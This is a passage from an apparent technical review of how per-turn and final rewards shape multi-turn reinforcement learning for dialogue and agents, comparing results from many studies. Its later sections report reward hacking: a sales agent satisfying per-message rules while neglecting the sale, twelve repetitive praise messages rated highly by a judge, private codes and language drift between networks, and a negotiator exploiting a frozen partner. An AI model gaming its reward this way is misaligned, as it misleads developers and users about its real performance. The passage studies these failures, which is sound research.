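$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t,\qquad \phi_t=\sqrt{x_t^2+y_t^2+z_t^2}.$$

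Suppose a user starts at $(-6,-8,0)$, a distance of 10 from the origin. A reply that adds 3 points of comfort reduces the distance to 7.81 and earns a reward of 2.19. Adding 3 points of understanding, which the user needs less, earns 1.46, and adding 3 points of encouragement, which the user doesn't need, earns −0.44.

Without discounting, the rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, which is the user's total improvement according to the judge. However, the user's state after each reply is calculated by adding all the judge's changes so far to the starting state, not by measuring it again, so errors can accumulate. If the judge overestimates the improvement on one coordinate by 0.2 points per reply, the error reaches 6 points after 30 replies.

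A reply may also help only later, for instance when a question leads the user to explain what is really wrong. MICA therefore combines two advantages with equal weight:

- **Delayed effect:** the algorithm compares the reply's return, with a discount factor of 0.95, with the returns from the same turn in other conversations that started from the same prompt, four conversations in all.
- **Immediate effect:** the algorithm compares the reply's own reward with the rewards of all replies in the four conversations.

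Zhang and colleagues normalise returns separately for each turn because the average return changes over the conversation, while the average immediate reward hardly does. But two conversations can be in very different states at the same turn. Suppose both start at a distance of 10 and end at 0, and the first reply reduces the distance to 4 in one and to 9 in the other. Without discounting, the second replies have returns of 4 and 9. The second reply in the slower conversation has the higher return only because the weak opening left more distance to cover. The immediate rewards of the first replies, 6 and 1, partly correct for this by giving more credit to the better opening.

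The table shows scores on EMPA, a test with 30 simulated users. The GRPO version used the same judge scores but summed them into one reward per conversation. The third column of scores comes from an algorithm that uses only each reply's immediate reward.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Immediate reward only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
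| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

MICA beat GRPO with every model. Both methods used the same information from the judge and the same number of conversations, so the better results came from giving each reply its own credit.

Rewarding the distance itself instead of its reduction gives late replies credit for help that earlier replies provided. With Qwen3-8B and normalisation over all turns, rewarding the distance raised the EMPA score only to 18.2, compared with 38.5 for rewarding the reduction. When the algorithm compared replies only with others from the same turn, the scores were closer, at 31.5 for the distance and 34.0 for the reduction.

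Switching among three judges in training changed each model's final EMPA score by at most 2.7 points. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the final test, so the policy had not just learned to score well with the judge used in training. But all the judges applied the same three-part scheme. On two tests that don't use it, EQ-Bench and EmoBench, the 32-billion-parameter model gained only 1.7 points on each, compared with 15.3 on EMPA.

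One of the published conversations suggests that the judge models may overlook repetition. A simulated user is delighted to have learned parallel parking, and the trained model responds with twelve messages of praise. The judge gave eleven of them the same rating, one point on each coordinate. Two of the messages call the user's progress more moving or more precious "than any external success". People might tire of such repetition, but the EMPA and EQ-Bench scores come from judge models alone.

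An overall score can also hide which part of a conversation improved. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), training raised the overall score on emotional support from 0.582 to 0.624. Most of the gain came from the score for the feasibility of the user's plan of action, which rose from 2.36 to 2.68. The score for the user's emotional improvement barely changed, from 2.29 to 2.31.

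### Separate rewards for the message and the sale

In selling, unlike in comforting, the quality of a message can conflict with the result of the conversation. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan with a separate reward for each. They call the method DuCA (dual-horizon credit assignment).

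Rules provide the reward for each message. A message of $\ell_t$ tokens gets a reward of $\exp\bigl(-(\ell_t-30)^2/2\sigma^2\bigr)$, which is 1 at the target length of 30 tokens and falls towards 0 for shorter or longer messages, at a rate set by the constant $\sigma$. A message that is too repetitive or too close to the standard sales script is supposed to get −2 instead, but the formula as printed applies this penalty only to messages that have both faults.

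The sum of these rewards is roughly the number of messages of about the right length, minus a penalty for repetitive ones. It doesn't measure whether the customer bought anything. A second reward, given at the end of the conversation, adds points for a conversion and deducts points for false promises and prohibited terms. A judge model decides from the transcript whether the customer intends to buy, so this reward doesn't measure actual sales either.

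If the algorithm adds the two rewards, the smaller one can have little effect on the total. For example, if the advantages for the final reward have a standard deviation of 5 and those for the message reward 0.5, a message one standard deviation better than average on the message reward contributes only about 0.1 to the normalised total. DuCA uses two critics, normalises each kind of advantage separately and then adds them with equal weight, so the same message contributes 1.

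The table shows results with simulated customers. Compliance is 100 minus the deductions for violations.

| Version | Conversion | Compliance | Repetition between messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |
| DuCA trained only on single turns | 21.64% | 60.09 | 41.75% |

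DuCA's conversion rate was 1.56 percentage points higher than GRPO's, but separate normalisation accounts for only 0.31 points of that difference. The rest must come from other differences between the methods, perhaps the critics. Repetition was also slightly lower without separate normalisation, when it should have been higher if the final reward had left the message reward with little effect. The idea behind the method may still be right in other settings, but this experiment gives it little support.

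The conversion rates are reported without margins of error. It would take about 6,000 test conversations per method for a difference of 1.56 points to be twice its standard error, and far more for a difference of 0.31 points.

Yang and colleagues report that compliance rose quickly with another algorithm, REINFORCE++, then collapsed after about 35 training steps. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which the agent learned to satisfy the rules for single messages and neglected the sale. Conversations averaged 9.91 turns with DuCA, compared with 12.49 with GRPO, so the DuCA agent didn't prolong them to collect more of the rewards given for each acceptable message.

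There are no results from live use of the trained agent. The researchers instead compared simulated conversion rates with real ones across 50 combinations of product category and customer type and found a correlation of 0.97. The simulator therefore predicts well which products sell to which customers, but a change in how the agent talks might not affect real customers the way it affects simulated ones. To test that, the company would have to let the old and new agents call similar groups of customers.

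### Rewarding an agent for talking

An agent trained only on the final result may stop talking if it can do the job alone. This happened in *CollabBench* (2026), which trains agents for two cooperative games, one about household chores and one about cooking. The agent's partner is a language model that plays people with different personalities, such as an anxious player or one who avoids communication. At each step, the agent can act in the game or send a message, so talking takes time.

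For finishing the chores in $n$ steps, the agent earns an efficiency reward of $\exp(-0.025\max(0,n-40))$. It also gets a reward at every step, with three parts:

- 0.01 for sending a message
- a judge model's rating of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the step was, from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.25
- a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action

The judge's rating is meant to stop the agent from sending empty messages to collect the first reward. The rating has ten levels, each worth about 0.025, so a message that lowers the rating by even one level loses more than the 0.01 it earns.

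The sum of the step rewards over a game is mostly the average rating multiplied by the number of steps. If the judge gives every step 0.6, a game of 60 steps earns 9 points from the ratings and a game of 80 steps earns 12. The efficiency reward falls only from 0.61 to 0.37, so an agent that maximised the total would play slowly. *CollabBench* avoids this by calculating separate advantages for efficiency and for the step rewards. It also sets the discount factor for the step rewards to 0.01, so each step gets almost no credit for later ratings.

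With the full reward, a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer steps to finish the chores, 71.6 instead of 84.5 in one role and 63.7 instead of 90.0 in the other. Its ratings for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy also rose. Without the step rewards, it became much more efficient but gradually stopped communicating. The same thing happened when the step rewards stayed in place but the partner had no particular personality, so the reward for talking was not enough by itself to keep the model talking.

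The automatic ratings exaggerate how much worse a silent agent is. The final evaluation deducts up to 2 of 5 points if fewer than 15% of an agent's steps are messages, so an agent that stops talking loses points even if its partner did not need to hear from it. DeepSeek-V3.1 both plays the partner and gives the ratings.

In a more independent test, 15 people each played the chores game with the untrained model, the model trained only for efficiency and the fully trained model. Both trained models finished in fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants rated the fully trained model much higher for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and described the efficiency-only model as efficient but cold. People therefore noticed the effect of the step rewards, although the study can't separate the effect of the reward for talking from that of the judge's ratings. The researchers still found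 the agent's communication and empathy imperfect, and they say that how to prevent reward hacking of ratings like the judge's is an open problem.

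## Direct comparisons of final and per-turn rewards

To isolate the effect of per-turn rewards, an experiment would have to keep the task, the model, the amount of training and the total reward the same, and vary only the timing of the reward. Most comparisons vary more than that. CoSIR received far more scores than Outcome-RL, for example, and SOTOPIA-RL's uniform scheme used predictions of the outcome instead of the outcome itself. The closest comparisons come from tool use, where a program can check each step. Studies of dialogue mostly show what models do or don't learn from a final reward alone.

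### A final reward for keeping a record

*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a final reward can teach a model to keep a written record of common ground. It used two collections of dialogues between people. In Meetup, two players describe rooms to find each other, and in Spot the Difference, they compare two similar pictures. The test questions refer back to things the speakers mentioned, such as the colour of the sofa in the second house one of them visited.

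One component of the system, the *writer*, turns the dialogue into a record of objects, their properties and events. A second component looks up the relevant entries, and a third answers the question. The researchers trained the writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the final answer was correct. One version of the writer had to fill in a fixed template, and another could write the record in any form. In a separate experiment, they trained the model to answer directly from the full dialogue. The table shows the share of answers that a judge model accepted, averaged over four types of question.

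| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Meetup | Spot the Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a record, untrained | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| Uses a record, writer trained with a template | 21% | 12% |
| Uses a record, writer trained without a template | 4% | 4% |
| Reads the full dialogue, untrained | 33.5% | 30.5% |
| Reads the full dialogue, better prompt | 50.5% | 47.5% |
| Reads the full dialogue, trained | 52% | 49% |

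The final reward made the records worse. It improved direct answers, but produced only six more correct answers out of 400 than a prompt with examples and advice.

Mohapatra and colleagues blame credit assignment for the records becoming worse than before training. A poor record was rewarded when the later components still found the right answer, and a good one got no reward when they misused it. This adds noise, but better records should still get more reward on average, so noise alone doesn't explain the decline. Another likely problem is that one question tests very little of a record. A record that is right about the sofa and wrong about everything else gets the full reward if the question is about the sofa.

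The researchers didn't test whether rewarding the record directly would have worked. They could have, because a program had generated the rooms and objects in the training dialogues and could have checked every entry in the record.

### High scores without common ground

The usefulness of a final reward also depends on whether the final score measures the right thing. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models that can read images played PhotoBook, a game in which each player has three pictures and must find out which of them the partner also has. Over three rounds, pairs of GPT-4.1 models scored an average of 15.0 out of 18, close to the 16.6 of human pairs. But GPT-4.1 used 800 words in about 15 turns, while people used 338 words in 74 turns. People also shortened their descriptions more as the game went on, because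 they could reuse expressions their partner already understood.

Part of GPT-4.1's score came from copying. Players often revealed their guesses, and their partners adopted them. In 56 of 150 rounds, both players had the same correct labels, for instance "common, different, common", so copying a correct partner gave full marks. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.10 points higher out of 6 in these rounds than in the others, and 0.26 points higher when prompted not to reveal their guesses. For people, the difference was less than 0.1.

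Imai and colleagues didn't train any models, so their study can't show what a model would learn from a reward. But using the game score as a final reward would reinforce copying whenever the labels coincide. A belief reward could have the same flaw, because revealing a guess that happens to match the partner's labels would raise the partner's probability for the correct answer.

### Collaborators that resist bad advice

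In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) trained models that built more common ground although they were not rewarded for it. In one of their tasks, a group sees four cards, such as U, S, 8 and 9, and must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9. A good collaborator should therefore accept an adviser's suggestion to turn over 9 but reject a suggestion to turn over 8, because nothing on the back of the 8 could break the rule.

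Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^tU_t\Bigr]-\lambda_H D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\bigr)-\lambda_I D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s^{\text{CF}},a)\bigr).$$

$U_t$ is the reward for progress on the task at turn $t$, and the second term keeps the policy close to a model that imitates good collaborators. The third term is the *counterfactual* penalty, where $s$ is the conversation so far and $a$ is the adviser's suggestion. In $s^{\text{CF}}$, the prompt also states that the suggestion will definitely not improve the collaborator's performance. The program calculates the probability of the collaborator's actual message with and without this statement. A large difference means the message depends on trusting the adviser, and the collaborator loses reward.

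Suppose the collaborator supports turning over a card with probability 0.8 after the adviser suggests it, but only 0.2 when the prompt calls the suggestion worthless. The divergence is $0.8\ln4-0.2\ln4\approx0.83$. With $\lambda_I=0.2$, the penalty is about 0.17, whether the advice is good or bad. If supporting a right card earns 1 point and supporting a wrong one loses 1 point, good advice raises the collaborator's task reward by 0.6 points on average and bad advice lowers it by 0.6. The collaborator therefore learns which advice is good from the task reward, while the penalty discourages it from following any advice. If the penalty is too large, the collaborator should start ignoring good advice too. In the experiments, a weight of 0.2 worked better than either 0.01 or 1.

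This is almost the reverse of the information reward in InfoPO, where Kong and colleagues reward the assistant when a user's answer changes its next message. The two rewards suit different situations. For example, a booking assistant should believe a diner who reports a shellfish allergy, but check before accepting the same diner's claim that the paella is safe.

In a second task, groups worked out the weights of coloured blocks with a balance scale. Nath and Krishnaswamy scored the groups by multiplying the number of statements in the common ground by the share that were correct. ICR scored 14.1, compared with 9.6 for DPO and 7.4 for PPO, the same algorithm as ICR but without the counterfactual penalty. On the card task, accuracy was 0.88 with ICR, 0.82 with DPO and 0.81 with PPO. In preliminary tests, rewarding the collaborators for reaching consensus often made their answers less accurate,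 possibly because the easiest way to agree is to accept whatever the others propose.

The results are weaker evidence for final rewards than they may seem, because the task reward arrived throughout the conversation. The common-ground measure for the card task also counts how many new kinds of solution came up in the discussion, but a group can consider many solutions without understanding one another.

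All the partners were language models, and GPT-4o gave the advice. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, trained the adviser instead of the collaborator, again using only language models as partners. One reason for using simulations is that useful interruptions are rare in human conversations. In 500 recorded group discussions of the card task, groups averaged only 3.5 probing questions out of about 34 utterances.

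### The same reward at different times

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, come closest to changing only the timing of the reward. Their model answers trivia questions in two turns, first searching Wikipedia and then giving an answer. The final reward is up to 1.2 points for a correct, well-formatted answer. In two of the three versions, the model can also earn up to 0.7 points for the search (0.2 for using the tool correctly and 0.5 if the results contain the answer). One of these versions adds the search points to the final reward, while the other, MT-GRPO, gives them to the search turn.

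| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Results contain the answer (0–0.5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Final answer only | 0 | 0% |
| Search and answer, added together at the end | 0.37 | 33.5% |
| Search and answer, each at its own turn | 0.39 | 50.1% |

The last two versions reward the same things, so the gap of 16.6 points comes from how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose that in one attempt the search finds the answer but the model then answers incorrectly, for a total reward of $0.7+0.2=0.9$. In another, the search finds nothing useful but the model remembers the answer, for a total of $0.2+1.2=1.4$. An algorithm that adds these rewards reinforces everything in the second attempt, including the bad search.

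MT-GRPO normalises the rewards for searching and answering separately. Suppose one of two attempts has a good search and a wrong answer, and the other has a bad search and a right answer. The good search and the right answer each have an advantage of $+1$, and the bad search and the wrong answer each have $-1$. The search turn gets its own advantage plus $\alpha$ times that of the answer, where $\alpha$ is at most 1, so the good search gets $1-\alpha$ and the bad one $-(1-\alpha)$. The answer turn gets only its own advantage. The searches were almost equally good in both trained versions, so most of the gain probably came from no longer rewarding or punishing the answer for the search. Separate normalisation also changes the relative weight of the two rewards, so the timing of the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

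With the final reward alone, the model gradually stopped searching. The researchers had switched off the penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, which may have made this more likely. An earlier version of the paper gives an accuracy of 20–30% for the weaker methods, so the accuracy of zero may not be typical of the ten training runs. Still, the model stopped doing something useful, and a booking assistant might likewise stop asking questions if its early questions rarely led to better bookings.

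MT-GRPO needs far more attempts in longer conversations, because it samples a new group of actions at every state it reaches. Two turns require no more attempts than ordinary GRPO, but with the 21 attempts per group that Wei and colleagues used, five turns would require $21^4=194{,}481$. All attempts must also have the same number of turns. The researchers therefore developed a PPO-based version without these limits, and report that per-turn rewards made its training faster and more stable on search and game tasks. *Turn-PPO* (2025) also uses a critic for whole turns, and objects that methods such as MT-GRPO often need their turn weights set by hand.

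### How often the reward arrives

More frequent rewards don't always help. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to play text adventures in TextWorld, where the player types commands such as "open box". They varied how often the game gave rewards and used two algorithms, PPO and RLOO. RLOO has no critic and compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. Before this training, the model won 29% of the games.

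| Average number of steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (only for finishing) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

With PPO, the intermediate level of feedback eliminated the benefit of training, while the most frequent feedback gave the best result. But each figure comes from 100 test games, so its standard error is about 5 percentage points. The drop from 41% to 29% is less than twice the standard error of the difference. The rise from 41% to 58% is about 2.4 times its standard error, and the rise from 35% to 55% with RLOO is about 2.9 times its standard error.

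These margins don't include differences between training runs, which can be large. In another experiment, Wang and Ammanabrolu varied the settings for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on simpler games. Increasing only the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, from 0.001 to 0.01, raised the success rate from 43% to 78%, a larger effect than any in the table. The TextWorld results therefore suggest that more frequent rewards can help, but they don't show which frequency is best.

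The researchers also compared rewards by training Qwen3-8B to repair real software. A reward for passing every test raised the score only from 4% to 4.2%, while a reward equal to the share of tests passed raised it to 22%. When language models wrote the tests that determined the reward, the score reached only 7.2% or 9.3%, depending on the model.

Wang and Ammanabrolu call the share of tests passed a dense reward, but it is a more detailed grade for the finished program rather than a score for each step. The result therefore supports the theoretical argument for replacing a pass-or-fail grade with a more detailed one. GRPO sampled only four attempts per task, so if at most 4% of attempts pass every test, at least 85% of groups contain no success and provide no signal under pass-or-fail grading. The size of the gain is less certain, because there were only 25 test tasks and the final score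 was the share of tests passed, the same quantity that the more detailed grade rewards.

### Rewards for finding information

When the correct answer is known, a program can measure how much each search helps the model predict it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) explains that IGPO, a 2025 method, does this for search agents. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), IGPO rewards each turn before the last by how much it raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The last turn gets the final reward. Each measurement takes one extra calculation and no additional text.

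Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, adapted the idea to a task in which the model chooses which documents to read before answering. If $e_1,\dots,e_t$ are the documents read so far, $q$ is the question and $y^*$ the correct answer, the reward for turn $t$ is

$$r_t=\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_t)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(y^*\mid q,e_1,\dots,e_{t-1}).$$

The probabilities come from a frozen copy of the original model, so the measure stays the same while the policy changes. Dou compared this method with GRPO on the final reward alone, using Qwen2.5-3B. The answer score is the word overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1. An output in the wrong format scores 0 in the table and receives a 2-point penalty in training.

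| Training steps | GRPO: score | GRPO: wrong format | CIGPO: score | CIGPO: wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.252 | 59.1% | 0.252 | 59.1% |
| 50 | 0.430 | 21.1% | 0.429 | 31.5% |
| 100 | 0.033 | 90.5% | 0.432 | 4.4% |
| 150 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.471 | 6.6% |
| 200 | 0.000 | 100% | 0.518 | 12.3% |

GRPO and CIGPO had the same scores after 50 steps, so the information reward didn't speed up early learning, but GRPO then collapsed and CIGPO didn't. Dou attributes the collapse to groups in which every attempt gets the same penalty, which gives the model no learning signal. This explains why GRPO didn't recover, but not why the collapse began. Dou used groups of only two attempts, and if failures were independent, both attempts would fail in just 4% of groups when 21% of outputs were in the wrong format. When 90.5% were in the wrong format, every attempt would fail in 82% of groups of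 two but only 20% of groups of 16, so larger groups might have allowed the model to recover.

The training objective also included a small bonus for varied output. This bonus keeps acting when the rewards stop providing a signal, and it may have helped push the model towards the garbled text it finally produced. CIGPO's progress was mixed. Between steps 100 and 200, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 24.2% to 15.0%, while its overlap score rose. The experiment shows that an information reward can keep a fragile training run going, but not that a well-configured final reward would have failed.

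### What a final reward teaches by itself

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined which decisions improve under a final reward. They put versions of a model from before and after training in the same situation, sampled 16 actions from each and compared the average quality. For programming, quality was the share of tests the code passed. For FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, they could calculate the exact value of every move.

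Training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a final reward mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes and did not improve its typical step. The trained model did better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in FrozenLake, but right after an error it did better in 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from such errors, it solved 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model.

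Recovery takes time, so the benefit of training depended on how many turns the model had. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved in at least one of eight attempts, at a quarter of the usual turn limit and at the full limit.

| Task | Untrained, quarter / full | Final reward, quarter / full | Final reward with varied limits, quarter / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% / 61.6% | 28.7% / 72.4% | 37.6% / 73.5% |
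| Programming | 34.0% / 48.3% | 29.2% / 59.0% | 38.1% / 61.2% |
| Using software tools | 3.0% / 26.4% | 2.5% / 30.2% | 8.5% / 30.8% |
| Database queries | 23.1% / 33.5% | 23.1% / 46.0% | 28.9% / 47.5% |

The last column comes from BudgetMix, which keeps the final reward but randomly changes the turn limit during training and tells the model how many turns remain. With a short limit, the model can't rely on fixing its mistakes later, so it has to make better decisions early.

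Zhu and colleagues also tested finer-grained credit assignment. In FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move helped under short turn limits. On the tool-use tasks, where nobody can calculate such values, finer-grained methods did no better than GRPO under short limits. One of these methods, GiGPO, compares actions that different attempts took in the same situation. Averaged over all tasks and limits, it scored 1.4 percentage points higher than GRPO with the smaller model but 3.5 lower with Qwen3-8B. BudgetMix raised GRPO's average by about 5 points with both models. Training with too generous a turn limit can therefore cause some of the apparent weakness of final rewards.

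### From tools to people

None of these studies tested its trained models with people, and all of those models were small. The table shows how well each comparison controlled for chance and training compute.

| Study | Model | Repeated training runs | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohapatra and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | None given | No second type of reward to compare |
| Nath and Krishnaswamy | Llama 3 8B | Three when testing the penalty's weight, none given for the main results | Same sampling as PPO, plus one probability calculation per message |
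| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten | Same number of attempts in the two-turn task |
| Wang and Ammanabrolu | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | None given | Same number of training games or tasks |
| Dou | Qwen2.5-3B | None given | Same number of steps, with extra probability calculations for CIGPO |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | None given | Same number of attempts per task |

Silent groups also occur in conversation, as the InfoPO experiments showed. Separating credit for an earlier turn from credit for the final answer, which helped in search tasks, probably helps in conversation too, as long as a program can check the earlier turn. A program can check whether a question led a simulated diner to mention the allergy, much as it checks whether search results contain an answer, but it usually can't do this with a real diner.

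Methods that compare attempts from the same situation are harder to transfer to dialogue, because transcripts almost never repeat. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* cites a 2025 proof that ordinary GRPO with only a final reward implicitly scores individual steps if the attempts in a group share identical beginnings. Conversations with clarifying questions rarely meet this condition.

Recovering from errors is also less useful in dialogue with people. A model can easily rewrite a failed database query, but a diner who has to correct the assistant three times may give up, and one with a shellfish allergy can't undo having eaten shellfish. Varying the turn limit may therefore be even more useful in dialogue than in tool use. It is easy with simulated users, and it favours an assistant that asks about allergies before it books.

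## Failures reported from training and from products

A reward measures only part of what a developer wants, and training can increase the reward at the expense of the rest. In the reported cases, models exploited the freedom to invent a code, an imbalance between two rewards, the weaknesses of a partner or user, and gaps in what automatic graders detect.

### Private codes

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a game with 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four styles and four shapes. A-BOT sees one object, and Q-BOT must find out two of its attributes in two rounds of questions and answers. Both networks start without any language and send arbitrary symbols. They receive a final reward of 1 if Q-BOT names both attributes correctly and −10 otherwise, and the algorithm credits every symbol with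 that reward.

The networks earned nearly the maximum reward in training. But when each had 64 symbols, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and used a pair of symbols as a code for the whole object. Two symbols allow 4,096 codes for only 64 objects. Kottur and colleagues discovered this by reading the exchanges and testing the networks on objects left out of training. The networks succeeded on only 25.6% of these, because they had no code for a new object.

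The researchers cut A-BOT's vocabulary to 12 symbols, one for each attribute value, but the meaning of an answer still depended on the round. They then cut it to four symbols and erased A-BOT's memory between rounds. After that, Q-BOT used a different symbol to ask about each attribute, and A-BOT's answers had the same meaning in both rounds.

Networks that have learned English can also lose it. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls. The networks then trained by negotiating with each other for a final reward, the value of the items they got, or zero without an agreement. When the researchers updated both networks, the messages diverged from human language, which is called *language drift*. A code that both networks can use gets the same reward as English, so the reward does nothing to preserve English.

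Lewis and colleagues prevented most of the drift by training only one network and freezing its partner. They also made one update on human dialogues after every four updates for reward. The trained network still predicted human messages slightly worse than before, but this may partly reflect a different negotiating strategy.

### Staying close to human language

Developers now often limit drift with the kind of penalty that kept the Among Us models close to their original language model. With the original as the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, training maximises

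$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. For a single message, the policy that maximises this is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{R(s,a)/\beta}.$$

If an English message and a coded one get the same reward, their relative probabilities stay as they were in the reference model, so the coded message remains improbable. But if the coded message gets 0.05 more and $\beta=0.01$, its probability relative to the English one grows by a factor of $e^5\approx148$. The penalty is therefore better at preventing drift that leaves the reward unchanged than drift that increases it.

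The other remedy is to mix in human data. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, tested it in a game where a speaker describes a picture and a listener picks it out of ten. Rounds of self-play usually made the listener worse at understanding English, and the next round of human data more than made up for the loss. Alternating worked much better than using all the human data first and ending with self-play. Starting with self-play also worked poorly, because the networks developed meanings they later had to unlearn. Freezing the speaker helped slightly. Each game had only one message, so the experiment can't show how much human data a long dialogue would need.

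More recently, Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study drift in the reasoning that models write before a final answer. They measure drift as the average divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{human}}\Vert\pi)$ between human text and the model's. They prove that a reward for the final answer alone puts no limit on drift, while training on a fixed collection of texts does. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

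This last theorem is weaker evidence about readability than it seems, because the divergence also grows when a model becomes surer of the right answer than people are. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model that reasons in perfect English and gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$ "drifts" without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come from the answers alone, but still count it as language drift.

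Their experiment is more informative about readability. They trained three small models on school mathematics, either with reinforcement learning or on example solutions. Other models tried to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. Reinforcement learning made two of the trained models' reasoning harder to follow. The third model's reasoning stayed as readable as it was after training on example solutions, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. This suggests that drift happens when a model learns something new.

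Messages in a dialogue may drift from ordinary language less than private reasoning does, because a listener has to understand them. This holds only if the listener is a person or a frozen model, since a listener that is also being trained can learn to understand the drifted language.

### An improvement reward that crowded out accuracy

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, which trains two models to answer sensitive requests. A conversation agent drafts an answer. A feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, an unnecessary refusal or good, and advises the conversation agent on how to revise it if it isn't good. A judge model scores each answer 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse needlessly, and 0 otherwise.

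The feedback agent's *improvement reward* is the score of the revised answer minus that of the draft. A second reward is for correct labels, which matter because they determine whether a revision takes place at all. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement reward dominated training and label accuracy fell unless they multiplied the two. The full reward is

$$R=\alpha\,R_{\text{improve}}R_{\text{label}}+\lambda R_{\text{label}}+\gamma R_{\text{format}},$$

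where $R_{\text{label}}$ is 1 if the label matches the judge's and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{format}}$ is a reward for output that a program can read. The table shows how multiplication changes the improvement reward.

| Draft | Feedback agent's label | Revised answer | Improvement reward | Multiplied by label reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Good | +1 | +1 |
| Unsafe | Unnecessary refusal | Good | +1 | 0 |
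| Good | Unsafe | Bad | −1 | 0 |
| Good | Good | No revision | 0 | 0 |

Multiplication removes the reward for advice that works despite a wrong label, but it also cancels every penalty for making an answer worse. Advice can lower the score only if the draft was good, and the agent advises on a good draft only when it has mislabelled that draft. The separate label reward, with weight $\lambda$, therefore has to discourage needless advice.

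In the second stage of training, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to zero, because most drafts were good by then and the feedback agent might otherwise have learned to label every draft as good. This left no reward for correctly leaving a good draft alone. On harmless requests that models often refuse, the agent intervened 43.1% of the time after the second stage, compared with 29.9% without it. The increase is consistent with the missing reward, although label accuracy on these requests rose slightly, from 58.3% to 60.6%.

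The evidence that one reward crowded out the other is also incomplete, because the main comparison omits a plain sum of the improvement and label rewards, where crowding out could occur. It covers the full reward, a version without the separate label reward, and a version with no label reward at all. Labels were most accurate with the full reward and least accurate with no label reward.

Rewarding the improvement worked better overall than rewarding the revised answer's score. It led to a lower average rate of unsafe answers to adversarial prompts (3.7% instead of 8.4%), though needless refusals were slightly more common (7.6% instead of 6.7%).

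### Partners and users who can be swayed

The frozen partner in the negotiation game kept the trained network's language from drifting away from human language, but the network could exploit the partner's weaknesses. Against this partner, reinforcement learning raised the network's average score from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10. Against people, the score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that networks trained or programmed to pursue the reward often repeated the same demand in different words. This worked on the frozen partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

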